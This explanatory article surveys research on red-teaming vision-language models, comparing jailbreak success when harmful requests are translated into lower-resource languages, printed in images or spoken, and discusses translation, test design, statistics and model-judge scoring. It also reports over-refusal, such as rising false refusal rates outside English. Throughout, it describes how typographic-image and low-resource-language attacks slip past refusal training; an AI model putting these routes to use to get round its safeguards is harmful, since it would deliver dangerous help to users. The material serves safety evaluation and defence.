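# Red-Teaming Vision-Language Models Across Languages and Input Channels

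## What does it mean to red-team a model by language and by input channel?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so a user can upload a photograph or a screenshot and ask about it. A model that also takes audio or video is usually called a multimodal model. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and red-teamers test these refusals by deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that most such tests of models that read images have used English. But a request can also arrive in Slovenian or Arabic, as words inside a picture, or as speech. Researchers who red-team by language and by input channel (the form in which a request reaches the model) put the same requests to a model in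 different languages and channels and compare how often each version gets a harmful answer.

### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and predicts the next token from all the vectors so far. It then adds that token to the sequence and repeats until the answer is finished. A picture has no tokens, so most vision-language models put two extra parts in front of the language model.

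*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A vision encoder $E$ turns each small patch of the image $X$ into a vector. A connector $C$ maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, giving $V = C(E(X))$. The language model receives the image vectors $V$ and the typed prompt's vectors $T$ as one sequence, $S = [V; T]$, and writes its answer token by token. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL sit in the language model's context like those of any other token.

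*LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) compares the two main connector designs. A resampler compresses the whole image into a fixed number of vectors (64 in the early model Flamingo), while a projection keeps one vector for every patch. Using fewer vectors takes less compute but preserves less detail, and small print is presumably among the details at risk. Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen 2.5 VL, has an intermediate design that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The team first trained the connector with the encoder and language model frozen, then trained all the parts together. Some models are structured differently. Fuyu-8B, one of the systems tested in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), has no separate image encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the language model.

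Sound enters the model in much the same way as images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts a recording into a spectrogram, a map of which frequencies are present at each moment. An audio encoder turns the spectrogram into vectors, each covering about 160 milliseconds of sound, and these join the text and image vectors in one sequence. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a small two-layer adapter between the audio encoder and the language model, which serves the same purpose as the connector for images.

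The language model therefore receives a different sequence of vectors depending on whether a sentence is typed, printed in an image or spoken aloud. Training pulls these sequences towards a shared meaning, but nothing in the architecture makes them identical, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in one form may not refuse it in the others.

### How models learn to refuse

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) outlines the standard training sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token over a huge quantity of raw internet text. It acquires most of its knowledge and languages at this stage, including harmful knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main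 model towards answers that score well. The last two steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Models learn to refuse mainly in the later stages of training, where some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Alignment can mean fitting an AI system to human values in general, but in studies of refusals it usually means training the model to both decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, call it "overkill" when a model refuses an innocent question because it contains a word like "kill" or "shoot".

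Developers cannot write an example for every request, so the model has to generalise from the examples it was trained on. NIST describes a class of attack that exploits this, called "mismatched generalization". Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training, so the model can answer some requests that look unlike anything it learned to refuse. One of NIST's examples is a request translated into a less common language.

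Published safety data is mostly in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were in English only. Datasets that cover many languages can still have little data in each. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited 21 resources for Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. These counts exclude companies' private safety data, which may be broader, so they make a gap likely without proving one in any particular commercial model.

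The ability to read, meanwhile, can spread much further than English. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team took its image captions mostly from Chinese and English sources, but added material for reading printed text in 39 other languages. If a developer extends a model's reading in this way and leaves its refusal examples behind, the gap that NIST describes gets wider. (Whether that happened with Qwen3-VL is a separate matter, and its reading data cannot settle it.)

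Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, argue that feedback on English answers tunes a model to the rhetoric of English jailbreaks, such as role-play and persuasion, while images pass through processing less tied to any language. They infer this from how training works and from the models' answers, because they only had access to the four commercial models they tested through the companies' interfaces.

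All of this assumes that the model understands the request. If it cannot read Slovenian words in an image, it may produce neither a harmful answer nor anything that resembles a refusal. Malik and colleagues call this safety-by-failure. Poor comprehension therefore lowers the count of harmful answers, while poor alignment raises it, so a low count in some language can result from either good alignment or poor comprehension.

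### Attacks, attackers and rates

NIST defines red-teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. Lin and colleagues add that it is a controlled process, usually run by the developers. However, universities and outside firms carried out many of the studies that vary language and channel. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training should have made it refuse. It can be elaborate, with an invented persona and pages of instructions, or a plain question in a language in which the model fails to refuse.

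The term "attack surface" comes from computer security. NIST's glossary defines it as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For a language model, that means every kind of input it accepts. Adding an image encoder adds such a point, and adding a language arguably does too, even though the text box stays the same.

Red-teaming by language and channel here means testing what NIST calls direct prompting attacks, in which the user types or uploads a harmful request that the model should refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read for the user, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. An image of written words can be used in either kind of attack.

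Two numbers recur in the results. Lin and colleagues give the usual formula for the attack success rate:

$$ASR = \frac{\sum_i I(Q_i)}{|D|}$$

Here $D$ is the set of test requests, $Q_i$ is one of them, and $I$ equals 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. The result depends on how $I$ is defined, and studies define it differently. *Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) used another language model to decide whether each answer was harmful or inappropriate. Ford and colleagues had people rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted any rating above 1 as a success. A result of 20% therefore means something different in each study.

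The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model explicitly declines. This rate and the success rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand, change the subject or give a harmless answer to a harmful question. In one of Derner and Batistič's conditions, 21% of requests succeeded and the model refused 54%, so at least 25% neither succeeded nor were refused.

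### The input channels

Seven kinds of input come up in this research.

| Input channel | What the model receives | Where the harmful content is |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | A written request | In the words |
| Typographic image | A picture of written words, alone or with a bland typed instruction | In the words, which the model has to read from pixels |
| Harmful picture, mild text | A picture of something dangerous or illegal, with an innocuous question | Mostly in the picture |
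| Harmless picture, harmful text | An ordinary office scene, say, with a question about committing fraud | In the typed words |
| Mixed image | A picture and printed words together in one image | In both parts of the image |
| Speech | A spoken request | In the words, which the model has to make out from sound |
| Computed pixel changes | An image with pixel values calculated to mislead the model | In a numerical pattern that may be invisible to people |

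Computed pixel changes differ from the other image channels, which need only ordinary pictures whose content a person can see. Pixel attacks work because pixel values, unlike words, vary continuously, so an attacker can search for small adjustments that push the model's output in a chosen direction. Malik and colleagues needed full access to the models' parameters for this, so they limited this part of their work to two open models, PALO and PARROT. Because such attacks exploit the network's numerical behaviour, a result about them is weak evidence of whether a model would refuse a plain sentence in a photograph.

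Red-teaming of vision-language models has used typographic images from early on. In the 2024 dataset from Li and colleagues, 400 of the 5,200 items test whether a text jailbreak still works as an image. Later studies differ in how they group input channels. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits its 100,440 image-text pairs by whether the harm lies mainly in the image or in the text. The image-dominant half contains equal numbers of pictures, typographic images and mixed images, and the text-dominant half pairs harmful questions with harmless pictures. Ford and colleagues group three constructions under a single "multimodal" condition. Of its 363 scenarios, 211 put harmful text beside a harmless image, 89 put the text inside the image, and 63 put a mild caption on a harmful image.

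In more than half of the scenarios behind Ford and colleagues' multimodal success rate, the harmful request is in plain typed text. Derner and Batistič measure their image success rate using images of black words on a white background, with no typed request. A reader who takes both rates as measuring the effect of adding an image will find contradictions that may not exist.

### One request in four cells

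Suppose a user asks how to forge a signature. The user can write the request in English or in Slovenian, a lower-resource language with less text to train on, and can send it as typed text or as a typographic image. This gives four combinations of language and input channel.

Refusal training is most likely to have covered the English text. The Slovenian text enters the model the same way, but as different tokens, so the model has to connect them with something it learned to refuse, probably in English. The words in the English image are familiar, but the encoder has to recover them from patches and the connector has to pass them on in a usable form. The Slovenian image combines both difficulties.

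Derner and Batistič ran these four conditions, among others, on June 14, 2025. They drew three samples of 140 harmful requests from an existing dataset and used the same requests in every language (how well translation keeps requests equivalent is a subject of its own). For GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, they found these average attack success rates:

| | Typed text | Typographic image |
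|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 5% |
| Slovenian | 2% | 21% |

The effect of language depends on the input channel. Switching from English to Slovenian adds 1 percentage point in typed text and 16 in images. The effect of the channel also depends on the language, since moving from text to image adds 4 points in English and 19 in Slovenian. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. If the two effects simply added to the 1% rate for English text, the rate for Slovenian images would be 1 + 1 + 4 = 6%. The measured rate is 21%, which is 15 points higher.

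One percent of 140 requests is only one or two requests, so the doubling from 1% to 2% is weak evidence of an effect. The 21% is about 29 requests in each sample, which is well above even the 10% expected from multiplying the effects instead of adding them.

An interaction can also reverse an effect. In the same test, switching from text to images lowered the success rate for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 11% to 4% in English but raised it from 5% to 22% in Slovenian. Whether images weaken this model's refusals therefore depends on the language.

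Until recently, few tests could have detected this. Shi and colleagues compared nine earlier safety benchmarks and found that most covered either several languages in text alone or images in very few languages. If someone had tested GPT-4.1 mini that way, with Slovenian text in one study and English images in another, they would have found increases of 1 and 4 points and missed the 21%.

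## How are the tests matched across languages and channels?

The four-cell comparison of GPT-4.1 mini works only because Derner and Batistič put the same requests in every cell. If the Slovenian requests had been more effective to begin with, the gap between 5% and 21% could have come from the requests and not from the language. A matched design rules this out in five steps:

1. Researchers fix a set of harmful requests, usually in English.
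2. They translate every request into every language.
3. They put every translation into every input channel, for example by typing it and by printing it in an image.
4. They send all the versions to every model under the same settings.
5. They compare versions of the same request with each other.

Requests differ a great deal in how easily they succeed. Ford and colleagues estimated that, among their 363 scenarios, one that was a standard deviation more effective than average had about 5.7 times the average odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If an average scenario succeeds 10% of the time, that one succeeds about 39% of the time, and one a standard deviation below average succeeds about 2%. The choice of scenario explained more of the variation than the choice of model. So comparing an English success rate from one study with a Slovenian rate from another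 reveals little about the effect of language if the studies used different requests, even if they tested the same model.

The settings also matter because language models normally choose each token partly at random. Shi and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and they cut every answer off at 256 tokens. Models tend to split Finnish or Arabic into more tokens than English, so the cap probably allows less text in those languages. Malik and colleagues averaged three runs. Derner and Batistič ran everything on one day, so a company was unlikely to update a model between languages. Ford and colleagues collected answers between October 2025 and January 2026, but sent each prompt to all four models at once.

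### Translating a harmful request

Ford and colleagues had two native speakers translate the scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third check that the translations kept the adversarial intent. They avoided machine translation because it tends to alter idiomatic language, which role-play and persuasion depend on. They also worried that commercial translation services might filter harmful text, some kinds more than others. Toned-down translations would lower the attack success rate in Spanish and make the tested model look safer than it is.

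Human translators can still make a prompt less persuasive. These two translated the English directly, without adapting it to Mexican culture, so a persona that sounds natural to an American might sound odd in Mexico. Ford and colleagues considered whether this explained why role-play and other verbal tactics worked less well in Spanish. They argued against it because harmful pictures worked better in Spanish, and a uniform cultural mismatch should have weakened every kind of attack. But the mismatch may not be uniform, because pictures depend less on phrasing. Awkward phrasing could weaken the verbal tactics without affecting the pictures, though this wouldn't explain why the pictures worked better in Spanish. Ford and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out translation effects on particular tactics.

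Derner and Batistič used NLLB, an open translation model, for most of their languages. For Valencian, they ran the Spanish translation through a separate tool, so both steps could add errors. Between them they speak all seven languages, and they checked a subset of the translations and judged them acceptable. They warn that the remaining errors could raise or lower the rates. An ambiguous sentence might get past a model's refusal training, or the model might not understand it.

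Such errors are a bigger problem for the language comparisons than for the channel comparisons. The typed Slovenian request and the Slovenian image contain the same sentence with the same mistakes, so the mistakes can't explain why the image succeeded so much more often, unless they matter more when the model has to read the words from an image. They could explain part of the difference between Slovenian and English.

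Malik and colleagues used five language models to produce competing translations into each of 11 languages. Separate runs of GPT models translated the candidates back into English and compared the results with the original. Native or proficient speakers then chose the final version from the best candidates. Back-translation catches changes in meaning better than changes in tone, because the model translating back into English can turn a stilted Urdu sentence into a fluent English one. GPT models took part in the translation, the back-translation and the comparison, so an error they all tend to make could pass every automatic check. The human reviewers are the main protection against this, though they were choosing among sentences that models had written.

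Softened harm is a particular risk with this method because the translating models have themselves had safety training. For the 66 abusive sentences used in their pixel attacks, Malik and colleagues instructed the models to preserve the type and severity of harm. A model can ignore such an instruction, and if every candidate translation is softened, the reviewer has no good one to choose.

Shi and colleagues give the fullest account of how much a careful check removes. They began with 145,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. At least two people with the right language skills reviewed each pair, and it stayed only if they agreed. They discarded 45,000 pairs, or 31%, and corrected 18.5% of the 100,440 they kept. These figures also include faulty pictures, illegible lettering and images that did not fit the text, so they are not a translation error rate. Still, they suggest that a spot check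 of machine output leaves many errors uncorrected.

The totals for discarded and retained pairs are all multiples of ten. This suggests that when a request failed in one language, Shi and colleagues dropped it from all ten, as a matched design requires. The English set therefore also loses requests that translate badly, which may include much of the slang and wordplay that real users type.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

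Even a flawlessly translated request can test something different from the original. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by an international network of government AI safety institutes and similar offices. One request, meant to test whether a model would help with a copyright violation, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where fulfilling the request would not have violated copyright because the poem's copyright expired on January 1, 2016.

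The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English and nine other languages, using only typed text. They translated over 6,000 prompts by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Cantonese needed heavy editing because the translation software kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters. Some prompts kept details from their place of origin, such as a Telugu prompt about the family of a man in Yokohama.

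Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not enough and that testers should adapt names, places and literary references to each culture. This makes the requests more natural but less comparable across languages. If a tester replaces a Japanese celebrity with a Telugu film star, the model may have more information about one than the other, and that difference can determine the result of a privacy test.

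Human reviewers counted an answer as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. Average acceptability was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, but the institutes did not disclose which was which. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, all within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable for at least one of the models.

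Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8% below the best other language on one model and 14% below on the other. These gaps somewhat overstate the English weakness, because the best of several languages will often beat English partly by luck. The results also come from one run per language, although repeated trial runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent.

In a follow-up, the network tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. The institutes translated 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, along with 132 simulated tools, from English into eight languages. The translators had to keep pieces of code consistent, because a tool could fail if they translated a name in the task but not in the tool.

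In an ordinary question-and-answer test, a garbled request tends to make a language look safer than it is, through safety-by-failure. In this agent test, garbling could also make a language look less safe, because for harmless tasks with a hidden risk, the institutes counted a technical failure to complete them as a fail. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that uneven translation added noise to the results.

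Pass rates showed no consistent pattern across languages. They averaged about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one, both unnamed. The larger model had its highest pass rate in English, but the smaller one did not. With 156 tasks and one run for each model and language, a difference of 2 percentage points is only about three tasks.

### Requests written by native speakers

The alternative to translation is to have people write requests in their own language. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this in November 2024 and described it in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). It brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. They acted as ordinary users and tried to draw out cultural stereotypes, once in English and once in a regional language. Each country tested three of four models: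 Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23-8B and a version of SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia. IMDA chose each country's three according to the languages they supported.

Native writers find things that a translated English dataset is likely to miss. In workshops before the event, participants listed the kinds of bias that mattered most in their countries. Those from India added caste, and those from South Korea added physical appearance. The experts also found that flattering questions worked particularly well, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

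Reviewers accepted 1,335 answers as successful exploits, 69.4% in regional languages and 30.6% in English. IMDA reads this split as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it adds that participants' language skills influenced the result. These figures are shares of the successes, not success rates, so equally strong safeguards would have produced the same split if participants had made 2.3 times as many attempts in their regional languages. The English sessions also had a different purpose, which was to test whether models understood local culture in English conversations. The challenge is good evidence that these biases exist in many languages, but it gives little indication of how much the language itself matters.

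A later edition focused instead on data leaks in AI applications and had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that participants again worked in English and regional languages. Because the two editions tested different risks and targets, comparing them cannot show whether the language gap has narrowed.

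A study could make its requests both realistic and matched by having native speakers write requests in each language and translators translate each request into all the other languages. If a model's safeguards looked weak in Thai only on requests translated from English, the translation would be the likely cause. The number of translations grows quickly, though, and ten languages with 100 native requests each would need 9,000.

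### Putting the words into an image

After translating the text, researchers have to turn it into an image. For typographic images, Shi and colleagues printed the translated words in black on a new white background for each language, rather than pasting them over the English version. They used fonts made for each script, set Arabic from right to left, wrapped lines at 1,024 pixels and had people check that every image was legible. Malik and colleagues checked their images for broken or cut-off characters and for text direction, especially in Arabic and Urdu.

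These checks guard against a false appearance of safety. Arabic letters join and change shape according to their position in a word, and simple software can print them separately or in the wrong order. The tester's software, rather than the model's reading ability, would then cause safety-by-failure. Human checks can catch bad printing, but an image that people can read may still be too hard for a particular model.

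Derner and Batistič avoided most of these problems by using only languages in the Latin script. But they printed each request on a single line, so longer requests make wider images, and a model that shrinks large images would receive smaller letters. If translations in some language run longer than the English, their images could be harder to read for reasons unrelated to alignment. This would most likely lower the success rate in that language, so it is unlikely to explain the high rate in Slovenian.

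The studies also differ in how closely the typed version matches the image version:

| Study | Typed version | Image version | Same wording in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and Batistič | The request alone | The request as an image, with no typed text | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | The request with a black image | Harmful words in an image, with a harmless typed prompt | Not necessarily, as the image may contain only key phrases |
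| Ford and colleagues | The scenario as text | The scenario rebuilt with a picture, often with the harmful part still typed | No, only the scenario and the attack strategy match |
| Shi and colleagues | A harmful question with a harmless picture | A harmful picture, printed key phrase or both, with a mild question | No, the two halves of the dataset contain different requests |

Shi and colleagues' data are therefore matched across languages but not across their image-dominant and text-dominant halves. A difference in results between the halves could come partly from the requests. Within one half, the requests could cause a difference between Finnish and English only through translation effects.

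Malik and colleagues added the black image so that the model receives a picture in both channels. A test by Shi and colleagues suggests that including an image affects the success rate. For English and Chinese, the average success rate of harmful typed questions on three models was 19% with no image, 34% with an image of random noise and 44% with a relevant picture. Some of these questions may refer to the picture, so removing it could have confused the models and lowered the 19% figure. Even so, a typed request with a black image differs slightly from a typed request alone, so the rates from Malik and colleagues and from Derner and Batistič are not directly comparable.

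Text that accompanies an image can change the result too. Derner and Batistič's images come with no typed text, so it is unclear whether the model should answer the printed sentence as a request or describe it as a picture. Malik and colleagues remove this ambiguity with a harmless typed prompt that points the model to the written instruction. But they also translated the prompt, so a model could fail because it misunderstood the prompt or because it could not read the image. To separate these causes, they added a mixed-language condition, with the prompt in English and the printed words in the other language.

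### Measuring an interaction

With matched requests in all four cells, the interaction is a matter of arithmetic. Take these invented success rates:

| | Typed text | Typographic image |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 15% |
| Slovenian | 20% | 40% |

Switching from English to Slovenian adds 10 percentage points in text and 25 in images. The interaction is the difference between these differences:

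$$(40 - 15) - (20 - 10) = 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Many statistical models, including the one Ford and colleagues used for attack success, work in odds instead. A rate $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 10% is 0.11, 20% is 0.25, 15% is 0.18 and 40% is 0.67. In text, Slovenian multiplies the odds by 2.25. In images it multiplies them by 3.78. Each of these numbers is an odds ratio, and the interaction is the ratio between them:

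$$\frac{3.78}{2.25} \approx 1.7$$

A value of 1 would mean that switching language has the same effect on the odds in both channels, and the Slovenian image rate would then have been about 28%. If the effects had added up in percentage points, it would have been 25%. The invented 40% is well above both, so the choice of scale does not affect the conclusion here.

Whether images appear to widen or narrow the language gap can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose that switching to Slovenian raises the rate from 2% to 4% in text and from 20% to 30% in images. The increase is larger in images when measured in percentage points (10 versus 2), but larger in text when measured as an odds ratio (2.04 versus 1.71).

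Both scales are valid. Percentage points show how many extra harmful answers to expect from a given number of requests, which is what matters to a company deploying the model. Odds are useful for comparing effects that start from very different rates, because a rate already near 0% or 100%, such as 2% or 98%, can move only slightly closer to that limit. A reversal like the one in Llama 4 Scout's results appears on both scales.

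Odds ratios are sensitive to rounding when rates are low. For GPT-4.1 mini, the 15-point interaction corresponds to a ratio of about 2.5. But if the published 1% for English text was really 0.5% or 1.5% before rounding, and the other three rates were off by similar amounts, the ratio could be anywhere from just under 1 to nearly 6, while the interaction in points would barely change.

Measuring an interaction also takes more data than a simple comparison, because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. Suppose each cell of the invented example held a different set of 140 requests. The 95% margin of error would be about 8 points for the effect of language in text and 13 points for the interaction, so the 15-point interaction would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using the same requests in every cell usually narrows these margins, because a request that succeeds easily in one cell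 tends to do so in all four, and its effect largely cancels out.

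## How are the answers scored, and what do the scores leave out?

Those margins of error cover only chance, not mistakes in sorting answers into successes and failures, which can be far larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and sent them to three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B). They translated the answers back into English and scored them in three ways. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave an attack success rate of 96.0%. A classifier trained on people's preferences between answers gave 62.7%. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, which checked whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was, gave 2.7%.

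Much of the gap seems to come from answers that neither refused nor helped. Of Vicuna's 50 final answers, 31 only translated the request back into English. These contained no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counted them as successes. The 2.7% isn't necessarily right either, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to check Qwen3-30B's scores against.

### What counts as a success

Studies of language differ over the same kind of answer. *Minionese*, a multilingual safety benchmark, uses a classifier called WildGuard and counts every answer that it does not label a refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026). Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, use GPT-4.1 as the judge and count an answer only if it substantively fulfils the harmful request. They label explicit refusals separately and call everything else "deflected", which mostly means off-topic or confused. Their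 figures for two models show how much depends on the rule (the last row is 100% minus the refusals):

| | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, African languages | Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | Gemini 3.1 Pro, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 39.9% | 38.1% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Refused | 56.3% | 17.8% | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| Deflected | 3.8% | 44.1% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Anything but a refusal | 43.7% | 82.2% | 24.0% | 46.4% |

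Language hardly matters for either model in the top row, which counts only harmful answers and so measures how much harmful help a user gets. But switching to an African language nearly doubles the success rate in the bottom row, which counts every non-refusal.

Ford and colleagues count each rating separately. Nine people rated each answer, so if three of them give it a 2 ("mildly harmful", which counts as a success) and six give it a 1, the answer adds a third of a success. A majority vote would count it as a failure. Derner and Batistič use GPT-4o as the only judge, and it gives a single yes or no. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) use GPT-5.2 to score answers from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal) and count anything below 4 as unsafe, so a doubtful answer in the middle of the scale raises their success rate.

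A success rate can also leave out the requests that already succeed in English, to isolate what another language adds. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests in English and 30 in Slovenian, and 18 requests succeed in both. The ordinary Slovenian rate is 30%. Among the 80 requests that the model handled safely in English, 12 succeed, so the restricted rate is 15%. This rate ignores the two requests that succeeded only in English, and its English baseline is zero by construction. If language made no difference and every request had a 20% chance of success on each try, the restricted rate would still be 20%. (The choice of which requests to leave out can also change how models rank.)

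The number of tries matters as well. If one answer has a probability $p$ of being harmful, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try has a probability $p$ of 1% of succeeding, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues tried each request four times, once per language, and kept the highest-scoring result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reached an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak by sending each request 50 times at a setting that makes answers very random. Some of the requests were also not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

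Derner and Batistič and Ford and colleagues collected one answer per version of a request, so their rates at least match on this point.

### Refusals and false refusals

Reporting the refusal rate beside the success rate lets a reader spot safety-by-failure, where a model gives few harmful answers because it could not understand the request. Malik and colleagues found that non-English words printed in images produced few harmful answers but also very few refusals, which suggests that the models could not read them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that a model that refuses less often has not necessarily given more harmful help.

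The safest approach is to label refusal and harm separately, as Derner and Batistič do. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses the same two yes-or-no questions, whether an answer refuses and whether it is harmful, and records the combinations. An answer can be both a refusal and harmful, for instance when a model apologises but then gives the instructions.

Sometimes the success rate is low because the model lacks the ability to comply. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B reproduced English song lyrics on request, which counted as a copyright violation, but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The published comparison therefore leaves out the copyright requests. This problem may be smaller in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether xAI's Grok models looked safer outside English because they misunderstood the requests. Only 2.2% of answers showed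 incomprehension, and correcting for it changed the success rates by less than 1%.

A high refusal rate is not enough to show that a model is behaving well, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) therefore pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. Shi and colleagues translated two existing sets of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, and added matching images. Gemma 3 12B had an attack success rate of 33% in English and Chinese and 27% in the other eight languages, but its false refusal rate rose from 2% to just over 5%. It may look safer in those eight languages partly because it refuses more prompts of every kind.

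A refusal doesn't always come from the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect safety scores only because the providers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect users, but these scores are not evidence that the models' own training carries over to other languages.

### People and models as judges

Ford and colleagues' raters were native speakers who did not know which model had written an answer or whether the prompt included an image. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also relies on people to label every answer, with a separate category for unrelated or nonsensical ones. Human rating does not scale well, since nine ratings for every answer from the 11 main models in Lingua-SafetyBench would come to almost ten million. Large studies therefore use a model as the judge and ask people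 to check a sample.

Shi and colleagues checked 3,840 answers from three models, 384 in each language. The judge, GPT-5, agreed with people on an average of 93.4% of the answers, ranging from 91.4% in Finnish to 95.8% in English. That is 33 disagreements in Finnish and 16 in English, so if the people were right, GPT-5 was wrong about twice as often in Finnish. A second judge, Qwen-Guard, averaged 92.6% agreement and was also best in English and worst in Finnish.

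GPT-5 received each question in English and the answer in its original language, which removes one source of misunderstanding. However, the judging instructions list only the question and answer as inputs, not the image. In the image-dominant half of the dataset, the question is harmless by design, so GPT-5 could miss harm that depends on the image.

Finnish and Norwegian are fairly well-resourced languages. For six African languages, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 250 answers per language. GPT-4.1's labels agreed less with theirs in lower-resource languages and in less commonly supported scripts. Other studies' checks were less thorough. Zhang and colleagues report 93–97% agreement between people and GPT-5.2, but on only 30 answers per language. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers, while checkers for the other non-English languages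 used Google Translate. Derner and Batistič inspected a subset of GPT-4o's labels and found them accurate overall, but didn't give an agreement rate.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, on safety and other tasks. It found that most relied on a single judge and many trusted its output too readily. In *A Translational Note*, the highest attack success rate for Yoruba, 24%, comes from six answers that a small classifier labelled unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

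To avoid the problem, *Minionese* translates answers into English before WildGuard scores them. This replaces the judge's errors with translation errors, and a fluent translation can make garbled instructions look usable.

### What a weaker judge does to a comparison of languages

A judge that makes more mistakes in Finnish than in English could make Finnish look less safe, safer or neither. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the expected success rate:

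$$\text{measured rate} = TPR \cdot \alpha + FPR \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true rate of harmful answers, $TPR$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $FPR$ is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. But for one model it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the other it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The same arithmetic applies to one model in two languages.

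Raw agreement does not separate missed harm from false alarms. If all 33 Finnish disagreements were false alarms, the judge would overstate the Finnish success rate in that sample by 8.6 percentage points. If all were misses, the judge would understate the rate by the same amount, and an even split would cancel out. Across Shi and colleagues' 11 main models, the average success rate was 44.0% in Finnish and 37.5% in English, a gap of 6.5 points. Judge error is unlikely to be lopsided enough to explain the whole gap, but the published agreement rates can't rule it out. The checked answers also came from only three models, and Shi and colleagues picked them for variety, so the error rates may differ elsewhere.

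Rescoring everything with Qwen-Guard left the broad conclusions unchanged, but not every model's result. With GPT-5 as the judge, the success rate for Llama 3.2 Vision was 22.8% in English and Chinese and 22.6% in the other languages. With Qwen-Guard, the rates were 21.8% and 24.3%, so changing only the judge produced a language gap of about 2.5 points. Even when two judges agree, they may share a weakness in the same language.

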